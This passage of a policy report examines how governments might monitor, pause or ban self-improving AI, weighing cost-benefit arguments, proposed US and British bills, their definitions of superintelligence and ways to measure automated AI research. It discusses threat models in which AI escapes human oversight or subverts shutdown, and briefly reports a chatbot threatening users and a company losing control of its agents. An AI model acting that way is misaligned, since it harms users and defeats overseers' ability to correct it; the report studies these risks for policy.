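The result for monitoring is very sensitive to q. If the programme averted only one ten-thousandth of the harm, it would need the same 10 percent chance as the ban. If officials collected reports that nobody had the power to act on, monitoring would avert nothing, and no probability of disaster could justify it. For a ban, q could even be negative, as Kurzweil's fear of underground research implies.

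### What learning is worth

Monitoring can also be worth its cost because it informs a later decision. In *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, Sunstein (2006) compares this to buying an option. Regulators who do not know how large or likely an irreversible harm is should pay to remain able to prevent it later.

Suppose, with the same invented figures, that there is an 80 percent chance that p is 1 percent and a 20 percent chance that it is 30 percent. The average is 6.8 percent, so a ban imposed today would cost more than it would be expected to save. Suppose also that two years of monitoring would reveal the true value of p, and that no disaster happens in the meantime. The government would then impose the ban only if p were 30 percent, in which case the ban would be worth $10 trillion after costs. There is a 20 percent chance of that, so the information is worth $2 trillion on average, or two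 thousand times the cost of the monitoring.

Watching before acting works only if the ban would still be effective after two years. If the ban would then prevent a quarter of the harm, the information is worth $500 billion. If it would prevent less than a sixth, the information is worth nothing, because the ban would cost more than the harm it prevented even in the dangerous case. The faster AI might run away, the less a government should rely on watching before it acts.

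People who expect to learn more about the risk of a runaway have reason to prefer steps they can undo. A government can stop collecting reports or lift a pause, but nobody can recall a model once its developer has published the weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Opponents of regulation can use the same reasoning, because a research team that breaks up during a pause may never re-form, and agencies seldom close.

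### What the sum leaves out

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to this whole way of deciding in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. A car insurer can estimate probabilities from past accidents, and a poker player can calculate them from the rules of the game. Forecasters of AI risk have neither similar past events nor a precise model to work from, so they give personal judgements, which often differ by orders of magnitude. Nobody can reliably estimate a policy's effects either, or even be sure whether it would reduce or increase the risk.

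The objection succeeds against the ban in the example, because people's estimates fall on both sides of 10 percent and the calculation can't settle who is right. It is weaker against cheap measures. A legislature that rejects the $1 billion programme is also judging, even if it never writes down a number, that the chance of disaster is below 0.1 percent or that the programme would work worse than its supporters expect.

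Narayanan and Kapoor also object that a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. The sum leaves out this loss of freedom. The objection is serious for a law that makes researchers get permission for their work, but much less serious for one that makes large companies report what they are doing. Applied strictly, though, the principle would let any reasonable sceptic block a safety rule until the harm had happened.

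### Tiny chances of enormous harm

With a large enough D, the calculation can justify almost anything. Suppose someone counts all the people who might ever live and puts the damage at $100 quintillion. The hypothetical ban would then be worth its cost even if the chance of disaster were one in ten million. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging, after a thought experiment in which an unarmed mugger persuades Pascal to hand over his wallet by promising an astronomical reward.

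At such odds, the calculation no longer favours either side. A ban also has a tiny chance of causing extinction, perhaps by starting a war or delaying an AI system that would have stopped a pandemic. Nobody can tell which of two one-in-ten-million chances is larger. The first premise must therefore refer to a chance supported by evidence and a plausible mechanism. Sunstein requires some scientific plausibility even for the strong precautionary principle.

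Runaway AI meets that standard because researchers can already measure AI's contribution to AI research. Monitoring can be justified without astronomical stakes. In the example, it was worth its cost at a probability of 0.1 percent, even with damage of less than one year's output. Legislators should distrust any case for a ban that works only when D includes trillions of future people.

### The benefits that delay would forfeit

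The forecast of runaway growth includes enormous gains as well as danger. Anthropic has written that AI able to build itself could do great good in science and healthcare, and Kurzweil counts the deaths from each year of delay.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that advanced AI would produce $10 trillion of benefits a year for a century, and that a disaster at the start would wipe out all of those benefits. A one-year delay costs $10 trillion, while a disaster costs $1,000 trillion. The delay is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of disaster by more than one percentage point. Doubling the yearly benefit does not change that threshold, because it doubles both the cost of the delay and the cost of a disaster. So expecting larger benefits from AI is not by itself a reason to oppose a delay.

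The length of the delay matters because a ten-year delay would have to lower the chance by ten percentage points to be justified. No delay lowers it unless people use the time to make AI safer. The calculation also treats a late benefit as almost as good as one that arrives on time, although patients who die during the delay would never receive it.

Some of the benefits may not depend on faster AI development. In a July 2026 conference talk, published as AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), Narayanan pointed out that clinical trials often need thousands of people and 10 to 15 years. He also argued that existing models could transform the economy over the next couple of decades, as organisations learn to use them. If he is right, a pause in building more powerful models would give up less than enthusiasts suppose, provided people could keep using current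 ones.

Clark (2026), who is helping to build the technology at Anthropic, wrote in *Import AI 458* that slowing development "elegantly" would likely be good because it would give humanity longer to deal with the consequences. He saw no coordinated global slowdown, and without one he expected development to continue at breakneck speed. His statement supports an agreement among all the leading developers, but it doesn't commit Anthropic to slowing down without one.

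### Does talk of a runaway distract from present harms?

After the 2023 open letter called for a pause, several researchers objected that it focused on the wrong problems. Computing's *'AI doom' letter sparks a backlash* quotes the linguist Emily Bender, who said the risks had never been about "too powerful AI" but about the concentration of power, damage to the supply of reliable information and the reproduction of existing injustices. Narayanan said that for each danger, the letter focused on a speculative future version instead of one that was already harming people.

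El Louadi describes three ways regulating because of a possible runaway could do damage. Money and attention could go to governing something that does not exist. The largest companies could present themselves as the only safe developers and so escape antitrust and privacy law. The public could come to accept present harms as necessary to prevent an apocalypse.

There is some evidence against the claim that talk of existential risk draws attention away from immediate harms. In survey experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi found in 2025 that reading about existential risk did not make people less concerned about immediate harms. However, the experiments measured public concern, not how legislators spend their time. A parliamentary committee can hold a limited number of hearings, so time spent on superintelligence leaves less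 for problems such as discrimination by hiring software.

El Louadi's second mechanism is the most serious, and it bears directly on the fourth premise. An expensive licence could protect the companies that can afford it. Legislators can reduce that danger by applying a rule only to the largest developers and enforcing competition law as before. A runaway could also cause the concentration of power that these critics fear, because it would widen the leading company's advantage over everyone else. So someone who cares only about corporate power has a reason to want to know what happens inside the leading laboratories.

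His objection that nobody can govern an entity that does not exist applies to rules about controlling a future superintelligence, but not to reporting duties for companies that are automating their research now.

### AI as normal technology

Instead of a runaway, Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to change society as much as the Industrial Revolution did, but over decades. A new capability has large effects only after companies have turned it into products, people have adopted them and organisations have changed how they work. For example, factory owners who simply replaced a steam engine with an electric generator gained little. According to Narayanan, it took 40 years to work out that electricity could carry power wherever it was needed, so factories could be laid out around an assembly line.

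His view of self-improving AI seems to have shifted slightly. O'Reilly, a technology publisher, quotes him as not expecting recursive self-improvement to be an exception to these patterns. In the AI as Normal Technology talk, he defended the framework "unless and until" a break such as recursive self-improvement makes the future unlike the past. He still expected the effects to be slow, partly because he thought AI would improve itself mainly at tasks a computer can check and would struggle much more with creativity. He added that some problems, such as predicting the exact weather a year ahead, have limits no intelligence can overcome.

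Slow adoption is a good reason to doubt that a laboratory breakthrough would suddenly put everyone out of work, but a much weaker reason to doubt that it could be dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this about misuse in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (May 2026), writing that an attacker does not have to wait for organisations to adapt. An AI company that uses its own model to build the next one also has little need to wait.

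Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with supporters of bans mainly about policy. They want governments to invest in resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. They oppose most nonproliferation measures, which limit who can build or obtain powerful AI. Controls on nuclear weapons were at least partly enforceable because the weapons need enriched uranium. Narayanan and Kapoor see no equivalent bottleneck for AI, since the techniques are widely known and rivals catch up within months. They conclude that restrictions would have to keep getting harsher and that one cheaper training method could defeat them all.

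They also point to the US government's attempt to restrict encryption software. Officials controlled its export and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Courts and later administrations undid the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. The episode shows that governments can forbid something valuable out of fear, but also that they can reverse the mistake.

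Narayanan and Kapoor understate how much AI development depends on chips, which are harder to obtain than published techniques. Resilience, like Kurzweil's virus defences, also works best when the first attack is survivable. But Narayanan and Kapoor are right that a restriction that gains only a few months is of little use unless somebody uses the time to strengthen defences.

They regard catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI system causes a disaster by acting against the intentions of its developers or users, as a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and research could show whether it is. Their example is an asteroid that astronomers gave about a 2 percent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until further measurements ruled it out. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* rejects the idea that people can classify some risks as speculative and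 then give them lower priority. The asteroid example supports that criticism. Astronomers did not set the asteroid aside while its path was uncertain, and they had reason to make more observations promptly because those could settle the question.

In practice, the Knight First Amendment Institute essay recommends much of what the four-premise argument supports. Narayanan and Kapoor want early warning systems, transparency from developers of high-stakes systems, reports of harmful incidents and protection for whistleblowers. They say these measures would be useful however AI develops.

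They treat the open release of powerful models separately, because it would spread defences and competition if AI is a normal technology but could make a superintelligence harder to control. They recommend pursuing such releases cautiously for now and being ready to change course. Since a release can't be undone, keeping options open calls for more caution with the most capable models than they propose.

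### Should policy wait for evidence?

In 2024 Rishi Bommasani and sixteen co-authors argued that highly committal policy should require strong evidence of the risks behind it. This sounds hard to dispute, because a government that restricts a technology on a mistaken forecast harms people for nothing, and people may not believe its next warning.

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell reply in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) that the standard of evidence should depend on the kind of rule. They call a rule substantive if it limits what developers may do with AI, and a process rule if it limits how they do it. In food law, a ban on an ingredient is substantive, while a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. Poor evidence can be a reason to postpone a substantive rule, but it is a reason to adopt a process rule, because the rule produces the missing evidence.

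Casper and colleagues list fifteen such measures. Regulators could require developers to register their most advanced systems, including unreleased ones, assess the risks and allow outside assessments, and disclose how much computing power they use and where. Companies would not provide all this information voluntarily. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on its causes. Lawyers commonly advise companies not to write down the dangers of their products, because an opponent could use the documents in court.

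A good safety record can also be misleading. The space shuttle *Challenger* flew nine successful missions before it broke apart in 1986, and those successes contributed to the neglect of safety warnings. A runaway could be even harder to predict from experience, because the systems that made it dangerous would be newer and more capable than those with a good record.

Casper and colleagues go too far when they call the risk from extra paperwork "practically negligible". Reports on security or research methods could help thieves and competitors if they leaked, and legal staff take up a larger share of a small company's budget than of Google's. Their comparison with the tobacco industry, which demanded more proof to delay regulation, shows that people can abuse calls for evidence, but not that anyone is doing so here.

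The two sides agree on more than their titles suggest. Bommasani and his co-authors apply their high standard only to highly committal policy, and they too called for a registry, evaluations and incident reporting. Casper and colleagues complain, though, that these proposals gave regulators no particular role. A role for regulators is crucial for a runaway because the best evidence comes from inside a few companies, which can withhold it, as Anthropic did with much of METR's evidence. A government that waits for public evidence therefore depends on those companies to release it.

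### Would the same rules make sense without a runaway?

Many of these measures have other justifications. Security requirements make sense even if AI isn't improving itself, because a criminal could still misuse a stolen model. Incident reports help prevent ordinary accidents, and whistleblowers can expose fraud as well as danger. If the hypothetical monitoring programme also averted $2 billion of expected harm from misuse, it would be worth its cost even if the chance of a runaway were zero.

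When misuse and accidents are enough to justify a law, they are a better basis for it than a possible runaway. Legislators can point to cases that have already happened, and people who think the singularity is a fantasy can still vote for the law. A law based on Kurzweil's forecast would lose credibility if 2029 passed without human-level machines, even if its security rules were still worth having.

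Misuse and accidents mostly justify rules about AI that people use. Narayanan and Kapoor think regulators are right to focus more on use than on development, with exceptions such as transparency. A law written on that basis might apply only once a company offers a model to customers, so it could miss a model that the company keeps to itself and uses to build a better one.

A possible runaway is the main reason to ask a company how much of its research is done by AI, how long each round of improvement takes and who can stop the process. It is also the main reason to consider limiting the speed of progress. In the invented example, a ban would have to avert at least $5 trillion of expected harm to be worth its cost. Without a runaway, all of that harm would have to come from misuse, accidents and other ordinary harms, most of which a government could reduce with cheaper rules.

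## Should self-improving or superintelligent AI be banned or paused?

In September 2026, legislators in the United States and Britain announced three bills that would forbid building certain kinds of AI. In December, a California state senator proposed a pause on self-improving AI. None of these bills had become law by early December, and the three national ones had little chance of passing soon. Their definitions of what nobody may build cover very different systems.

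### The open letters

The Future of Life Institute's March 2023 letter, which Kurzweil declined to sign, called on laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not agree. It warned mainly of a race to build systems that even their developers could not understand or control, and did not base its case on self-improving AI.

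No leading laboratory announced a pause. Outsiders would have struggled to tell when another system passed GPT-4, because OpenAI had not disclosed how much compute it used to train that model. In April 2023 Sam Altman said OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time, so a six-month pause might have done his company little harm.

In October 2025 the institute published a much shorter statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence, which it defined as AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The prohibition would last until there was broad scientific consensus that developers could build such AI safely and controllably, and strong public support for building it. The signers included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Prince Harry, and Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon.

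This proposal is based on capability alone, and it does not say who would enforce it. Its first condition would also be very hard to meet, because engineers usually agree that a machine is safe after testing it or similar machines, and the prohibition rules out the most informative tests. Researchers could study weaker systems instead, but they would have to agree that the results apply to much stronger ones.

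### The bills in Congress

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on September 3, 2026. Barrett (2026) reports in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* that they presented it on September 23. According to their official summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill would permanently forbid any person or entity to develop or deploy superintelligence. It would also pause "advanced AI development" until a new cabinet-level agency was running and had set rules for reviewing models.

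The agency would monitor the most advanced systems and supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. People who broke the law could get up to 20 years in prison, and companies would face the "corporate death penalty", which usually means the state dissolves them.

The sponsors' main argument for the ban is the risk of losing control of AI. Their announcement, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, published by Senator Bernie Sanders's office, cites a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI lost control of a large number of its own AI agents. It adds that OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic have all promised to halt or pause development if their safeguards prove inadequate, and presents the bill as a way to hold them to those promises. But each company promised to stop only under certain conditions, and kept the right to judge whether those conditions had been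 met. The bill would stop all of them at once, regardless of their safeguards.

Nobody can say how long the pause would last, but the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau offers a rough guide. Congress created the bureau in July 2010, it opened a year later, and its main mortgage rules took effect in January 2014. On that timetable the pause would last three and a half years. A president could end it sooner by approving weak rules or prolong it by never finishing them.

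Sanders had already introduced a bill for a simpler kind of pause in March 2026. The US Senate's *To impose a moratorium on the construction of new data centers* (2026) would stop construction until Congress passed a law protecting the public from the dangers of AI. The Senate referred it to its Commerce Committee. An inspector can recognise a building site far more easily than a superintelligence, but laboratories could go on developing AI in their existing data centres.

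Representative Ro Khanna of California is planning a bill, the Human Control Over AI Act, that would ban models that recursively self-improve and models that change their own core objectives, containment or shutdown controls. The ban would end once federal safeguards existed and a new agency had approved the activity. Khanna gave CNBC a summary of the bill, and Stan (2026) describes its terms in *Ro Khanna plans a bill to ban self-improving AI, CNBC reports*.

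Khanna's agency would also license the training and deployment of models from the leading companies, and independent auditors inside each laboratory would report to it. Employees who disabled safeguards or knowingly deployed an unauthorised system would face criminal penalties. His bill depends more on the argument about runaway growth than the other two national bills do, because it forbids the feedback itself at any level of capability. He also cites the risk of losing control, and told CNBC that there was "a civilizational extinction risk".

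Neither bill had good prospects. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* described Sanders's bill as unlikely to get far because it conflicted with the policies of the Trump administration and the Republican majority in Congress. Both bills will also lapse if they have not passed by the time a new Congress begins on January 3, 2027, and would then have to be reintroduced.

On December 7, 2026, California state senator Jerry McNerney introduced SB 11, a temporary moratorium that the San Francisco Focal's *California Lawmakers Move to Curb Self-Improving AI with New Oversight Bills* (2026) describes as a pause on developing recursive self-improvement technology. KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) places it in a package that also covers human oversight and emergency shutdown plans. The moratorium has attracted less attention than two monitoring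 bills introduced the same day. Mowshowitz's *RTFB* (2026) endorses both of those bills but does not discuss SB 11. Congress could block all three. A bipartisan discussion draft would override state laws on AI model development for three years, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026).

### Sobel's bill in Britain

The British Parliament had discussed the danger before anyone proposed a ban there. In November 2025 a government minister, Baroness Lloyd, wrote that the possibility of superintelligence "must be taken seriously" but that Britain already regulated AI (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). In a Lords debate in January, Lord Fairfax quoted a warning from the head of MI5, the domestic intelligence service, about autonomous systems that might evade human control (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

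Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill on September 8, 2026. ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns against superintelligence, wrote it with help from the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg, according to the group's *UK ASI Draft Bill*. The details below come from ControlAI's full draft, *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*. Its definition of superintelligence closely matches the one Pinsent Masons quotes from the bill in Parliament, but other clauses may have changed.

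Under the draft, anyone who intentionally develops superintelligence, or recklessly risks doing so, could go to prison for life. A company could pay £18 million or 10 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater, and a court would normally order its models and training data destroyed. The prohibition has no end date. The Home Secretary would enforce it through inspections without the usual notice, orders to suspend work, and emergency directions lasting up to six months at a time.

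The draft also restricts what ControlAI calls precursors. Companies that supply large amounts of AI computing would have to keep registers of their customers. Developers would have to take precautions against making their systems better at hacking, manipulating people, acquiring money, and developing dangerous technologies such as weapons. Automating AI research would be an offence in itself, with the same maximum penalty as building superintelligence.

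So the bill defines the outcome it is ultimately meant to prevent in terms of loss of control, and treats runaway growth as a reason to intervene earlier. Sobel made both arguments when he introduced the bill, telling Parliament that superintelligence would be able to improve and copy itself and resist being shut down, and that "no company, government or individual" knew how to control it.

Private members' bills like Sobel's rarely become law. Figueiredo (2026) reports in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* that the government would not support Sobel's bill but was exploring narrower measures against risks to national security. Sobel points out that more than 125 parliamentarians have joined ControlAI's coalition. But they support binding rules on the most powerful AI, which some of them may regard as less than a ban.

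### What counts as superintelligence?

Sanders and Casar define an AI system as superintelligent if it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, for example by overthrowing the US government. A system would also qualify if it showed abilities that "match or exceed" those of humans across a broad range of tasks, or if someone could easily modify it to do so.

The second definition covers AI that only equals people at many kinds of mental work, which is well short of what most people mean by superintelligence. Kurzweil expects this human-level AI by 2029. On the day Sanders announced his bill, OpenAI released a model called Astra. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* reports that the company's president, Greg Brockman, said it might be powerful enough to count as artificial general intelligence. If it does count, the bill could require the agency to destroy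 a product that people were already using.

The sponsors have also described their target more narrowly. Their press release refers to systems that "surpass human intelligence", and Sanders wrote on X about a mind that is smarter than any human and can operate beyond our control. Neither description covers a system that only equals human intelligence. The press release also lists the ability to subvert shutdown commands as one of the grounds for a ban, but in the summary it is a dangerous capability that the agency would require developers to remove.

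A reader could not apply "match or exceed" without knowing which humans to compare the model with. A model that writes contracts better than the average adult may still be worse than most lawyers. The phrase "easily be modified" is also hard to apply, because a model can do far more once an engineer connects it to software tools, and a developer may not know in advance what others will connect to it.

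Sobel's bill defines superintelligence without comparing AI systems to people. A system qualifies if it can seriously damage Britain's security because it can neutralise, evade or subvert the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. This definition is closer to the actual danger, but it covers some systems that are not very intelligent. The table applies the three definitions to four imaginary systems.

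| System | 2025 statement | Sanders and Casar | Sobel's bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chess program that beats every human player | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| An assistant that does most office work as well as an average employee | Allowed | Banned | Allowed, unless it could also defeat the authorities |
| A narrow hacking system that could disable police and military networks | Allowed | Unclear | Banned |
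| A system far better than every person at every mental task | Banned | Banned | Almost certainly banned |

Sobel had previously proposed another definition. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* quotes his amendment as covering systems that can "autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight, and upend international stability". A system would have to be able to do all three, and to compromise security on its own, so the definition would probably not cover the hacking system in the table.

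All these definitions describe a finished system, but a ban is meant to stop anyone from building one. Before a training run, developers can estimate how good a model will be, but they cannot list everything it will be able to do. A law that applies only to proven superintelligence would apply too late, while a law that applies to any run that might produce it would have to specify what probability is too high.

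ControlAI's draft deals with this through its rules on recklessness and precursor skills, but those rules create other difficulties. A security company might train an AI system to break into its clients' networks so that the clients can fix the weaknesses. The draft would treat this as facilitating superintelligence, because the company would be deliberately improving a skill on ControlAI's list, and the company could not defend itself by showing that it meant well. Parliament would need to add an exemption for such work and define that too.

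### What counts as self-improvement?

Today, companies usually use one model to help build another, with people directing the work, rather than having a model rewrite itself. Khanna's ban on models that "recursively self-improve" could therefore cover only models that change themselves, which no leading laboratory relies on, or it could cover any model that helps build its successor, which would forbid what all the leading laboratories do every day.

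ControlAI's draft is more precise. It covers AI systems that choose research questions, design or train other systems, produce training data, change the signals used in training, or design AI chips. An offence requires "material autonomy", which means that the AI system determines or materially influences the aims, designs or methods of the research, and that nobody specified or approved them before each important stage.

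The next table applies Khanna's ban and the draft's rule on automated research to some common or likely practices.

| Practice | Khanna, narrow reading | Khanna, broad reading | ControlAI's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model changes its own weights without anyone's approval | Banned | Banned | Banned |
| Engineers use AI to write training code and approve each stage | Allowed | Banned | Allowed |
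| A model generates training data by a method that people approved | Allowed | Banned | Allowed |
| AI agents choose and run training experiments overnight by themselves | Allowed | Banned | Banned |
| An AI system designs a new AI chip without human approval at each stage | Allowed | Unclear | Banned |

The draft's distinction is sensible, because a person who must approve each stage can slow the loop down or stop it. But the rule on automated research leaves a large gap, because it doesn't say that the human involvement must be more than a formality. ControlAI disregards "nominal or perfunctory" involvement when it defines dangerous skills, but not in this rule, so a laboratory might stay within the law by having an employee approve hundreds of AI-written plans a day without reading them. The definition of autonomy also mistakenly refers to its own subsection instead of the one before.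 Both problems would be easy to correct.

A harder problem is that the rule would cover safety research. Claude agents designed all the experiments in Anthropic's study of whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. If Anthropic had run the study in Britain without approving those designs beforehand, it would probably have committed an offence under the draft. Supporters could answer that AI systems should not do unsupervised research on supervising AI. Still, if only automated safety research can keep up with advanced AI, the ban would eliminate that research along with the danger.

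### Enforcement

Training a leading model takes so many chips that a government can find out who has them, which is why ControlAI wants registers of computing customers. Counting chips works less well against self-improvement. The same chips can serve customers during the day and run AI research at night, so an inspector has to know what a laboratory is doing with them. Khanna's auditors and ControlAI's inspections both address this, but the auditors would probably learn more because they would be at the laboratory all the time.

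ControlAI's draft also relies on people reporting offences. Researchers who risk a life sentence have good reason to hide an accident, so the draft would reduce liability for those who report one, provided they had taken the required precautions. It would also protect whistleblowers from prosecution and retaliation. The system would depend heavily on details left to later regulations.

A permanent ban becomes harder to enforce as training methods improve. If software efficiency triples every year, as Cunningham and colleagues assume, a system that takes 100,000 chips to train today would take about 3,700 in three years and about 140 in six, even if chips got no better. Inspectors would have to watch ever smaller companies. This is a strong argument against a ban that limits only large training runs, but a weaker one against ControlAI's draft, which would also slow the research that makes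 training more efficient.

If a temporary pause stops training runs but lets companies keep buying chips and improving their methods, their next models may be much better than the last. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute grows tenfold each year. At that rate, a two-year pause could end in a single hundredfold jump instead of several smaller steps. Regulators would have more time to prepare but fewer intermediate systems to learn from. Sanders and Casar would have to specify whether their pause on "advanced AI development" covers research and chip purchases as well as training.

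### Rival countries

The usual objection to a national ban, that another country will build the technology instead, is especially strong for Britain. ControlAI's draft covers only work with a substantial part in the United Kingdom, so a company such as Google DeepMind, which is based in London, could move the banned research to California. A superintelligence in an American data centre could presumably attack British infrastructure just as well as the rogue power Sobel warned of inside British ones.

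The sponsors reply that national laws are a first step. ControlAI's draft would require the Home Secretary to seek a worldwide ban and to convene ministers from several countries at least twice a year. Sobel wants Britain to use its 2027 G20 chairmanship for this purpose. Sanders and Casar would make an international ban US policy, and Khanna would seek enforceable agreements with China. Both American bills add export controls, which could slow a rival that refused to join.

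Some laboratories have said they might accept such an agreement. Early in 2026 Demis Hassabis said he would support a pause if he knew other countries and companies would also stop, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said he favoured trying to slow down on similar terms. These offers commit the companies to little while no agreement exists, but they suggest that the companies object mainly to stopping alone.

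Whether an agreement could last depends on whether each government thinks it could control superintelligence. If both think nobody could, each would prefer to stop as long as the other does, and reliable inspections might be enough to reassure them. If each thinks it could control its own, each has a reason to cheat, and the agreement would need penalties too. Josh Becker, the sponsor of one of California's monitoring bills, takes the first view. In a statement quoted by Newsweek, he said that "we will not win the AI race" by creating a system beyond human understanding or control. That argument will not persuade a government that thinks its own engineers could keep such a system under control.

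Until other countries agree, a ban in the United States, where most of the leading laboratories are, would have more effect than one in Britain. The United States would also lose more if a rival carried on. Competitors are only months behind, so American companies would probably lose their lead during a three-year pause unless export controls delayed those competitors by about as long.

### Lost benefits

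Supporters of a ban say it would leave most of AI's benefits untouched. Sobel told Parliament that AI promised "vast benefits for science, medicine and the UK's prosperity", but that superintelligence was different because it would not be a tool. LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) argues for a law that would make pursuing superintelligence illegal and redirect companies towards safer kinds of growth.

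The reply succeeds only if the law can distinguish the tools from superintelligence. The definition in the 2025 statement mostly makes this possible, since a system that reads medical scans or predicts protein shapes does not outperform everyone at everything. Under a "match or exceed" definition, the ban would include general assistants that help with medicine, programming and teaching, and these assistants provide many of the benefits.

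ControlAI's draft might also hold back more progress than Sobel suggests. It requires developers to manage any ability that could indirectly improve one of the four dangerous skills. Better programming makes a model better at hacking, and a better understanding of people makes it better at manipulating them. A strict Home Secretary could use this clause to block nearly every useful improvement. But the draft requires the burden on developers to be proportionate to the risk. The government would also have to explain to Parliament how each precaution was supposed to work, and review that explanation at least every six months.

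### Concentration of power

Sanders says that "a handful of Big Tech oligarchs" should not decide the future of humanity. Without a ban, the first company to automate its research could gain an enormous advantage over its competitors and perhaps over governments. A ban would address that danger directly, and it appeals to people who doubt that superintelligence would escape control but don't want its owners to control it either.

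But a ban can protect the same companies. During a pause, the laboratories with the best models could keep selling them while nobody was allowed to train a better one. Google could afford the licences and extensive liability insurance that Khanna would require more easily than a new competitor could. His agency would spare small companies much of the burden by concentrating on OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, though it might have to cover more companies as training became cheaper.

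Governments are also a danger. A ban that exempted the armed forces would give the state a monopoly on the most powerful technology, probably in secret. ControlAI's draft guards against this by binding the Crown, so British ministries and the military could not lawfully build superintelligence either. Sanders and Casar's bill forbids any "person or entity" from building it, but would need to make clear that this includes the Pentagon.

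The draft gives the Home Secretary a great deal of power in other ways. The minister could order a company to stop using an AI system for six months, even if the company had broken no law, and could renew the order after explaining the reasons to Parliament. The draft tells the minister to consider whether a milder measure would be enough but does not require a judge to approve the order before it takes effect.

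## Can regulators detect runaway growth in time to act?

A government could measure how much AI is speeding up its own development and impose duties only when a measurement crosses a stated level, rather than forbid self-improving AI. This trigger-based rule leaves ordinary research alone, and legislators can adopt it without first agreeing on whether runaway growth will happen. It works only if the measurements reflect AI's actual effect on its own development and officials can respond before growth makes their response useless.

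### Requests for a way to slow down

In a June 2026 essay that described how much of its code Claude was writing, Anthropic said it would be good "to have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development" (quoted in Scientific American). Anthropic asked only for the option, though Fortune (2026) reported the essay as a call for an industrywide pause. Nobody has that option today, because no company can check whether its rivals have stopped.

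On July 28, employees of several leading laboratories published the statement "Pacing the Frontier". SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported 1,134 signatories on the first day, including Anthropic's chief executive and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. The signatories wrote that the leading companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, and that competition stops any one company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

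The statement doesn't call for a pause now, which helps explain why people with very different views signed it. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* quotes two OpenAI signatories. Dean Ball did not know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary, while Leo Gao thought survival depended on one. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement. By one count, about 10 percent of Anthropic's employees had signed, compared with about 3 percent of OpenAI's and 2 percent of Google's AI staff.

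Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who thinks superintelligence would probably kill everyone, found the wording too mild. He argued that security measures and oversight would be futile once self-improvement began in earnest. If he is right, monitoring helps only if it leads someone to stop the process early.

In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*, Bores, Gounardes and colleagues (2026), state legislators who sponsored such laws in New York, Illinois and California, called on the laboratories to negotiate a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" immediately and let third parties verify it. They expected AI to advance faster than governments could act. But competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to hold back their products, so the companies would probably need a government's permission first. One OpenAI signatory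 of the July statement also raised this problem.

### The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act

In August 2026, George Whitesides, a Democrat from California, and Pat Harrigan, a Republican from North Carolina, introduced a bill in the House of Representatives to monitor the feedback loop. It would give the work to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, whose Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests advanced models for the federal government. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act* (2026) has three provisions:

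- The institute would assess trends in what AI systems can do, including their ability to carry out AI research autonomously.
- A developer that signs an agreement to have a model tested before release would have to disclose, on request, how far AI helped to build it. The institute could ask for figures the company already keeps, an estimate of the work AI did without human review, and the method behind that estimate.
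- The tests would have to cover the model's own ability to do AI research autonomously.

The bill sets no threshold or penalty, and the testing agreements are voluntary. A developer that did not want to answer could decline to sign, and the government would get neither the test nor the information.

The agreements also cover only testing before release. *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*, from his office, notes that the public does not always see a laboratory's most advanced systems, but the bill addresses this only indirectly. If a company used an unreleased model to build a product, officials could learn about the model's role when they tested the product, but that round of improvement would already be over.

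The sponsors present their bill as a direct response to "Pacing the Frontier". It would provide some of the information needed to pace AI development, at little cost to the companies, but no way to slow that development.

### What could a regulator measure?

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes fourteen measures of how far AI has taken over AI research and whether people can still oversee it. Cunningham and colleagues list the data they would like companies to publish, and Ord suggests reporting generation time. The table compares five kinds of measurement.

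| Measurement | What it would show | Who has the data | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | The size of training runs | The developer, with partial checks through chip sellers and cloud companies | It misses better algorithms |
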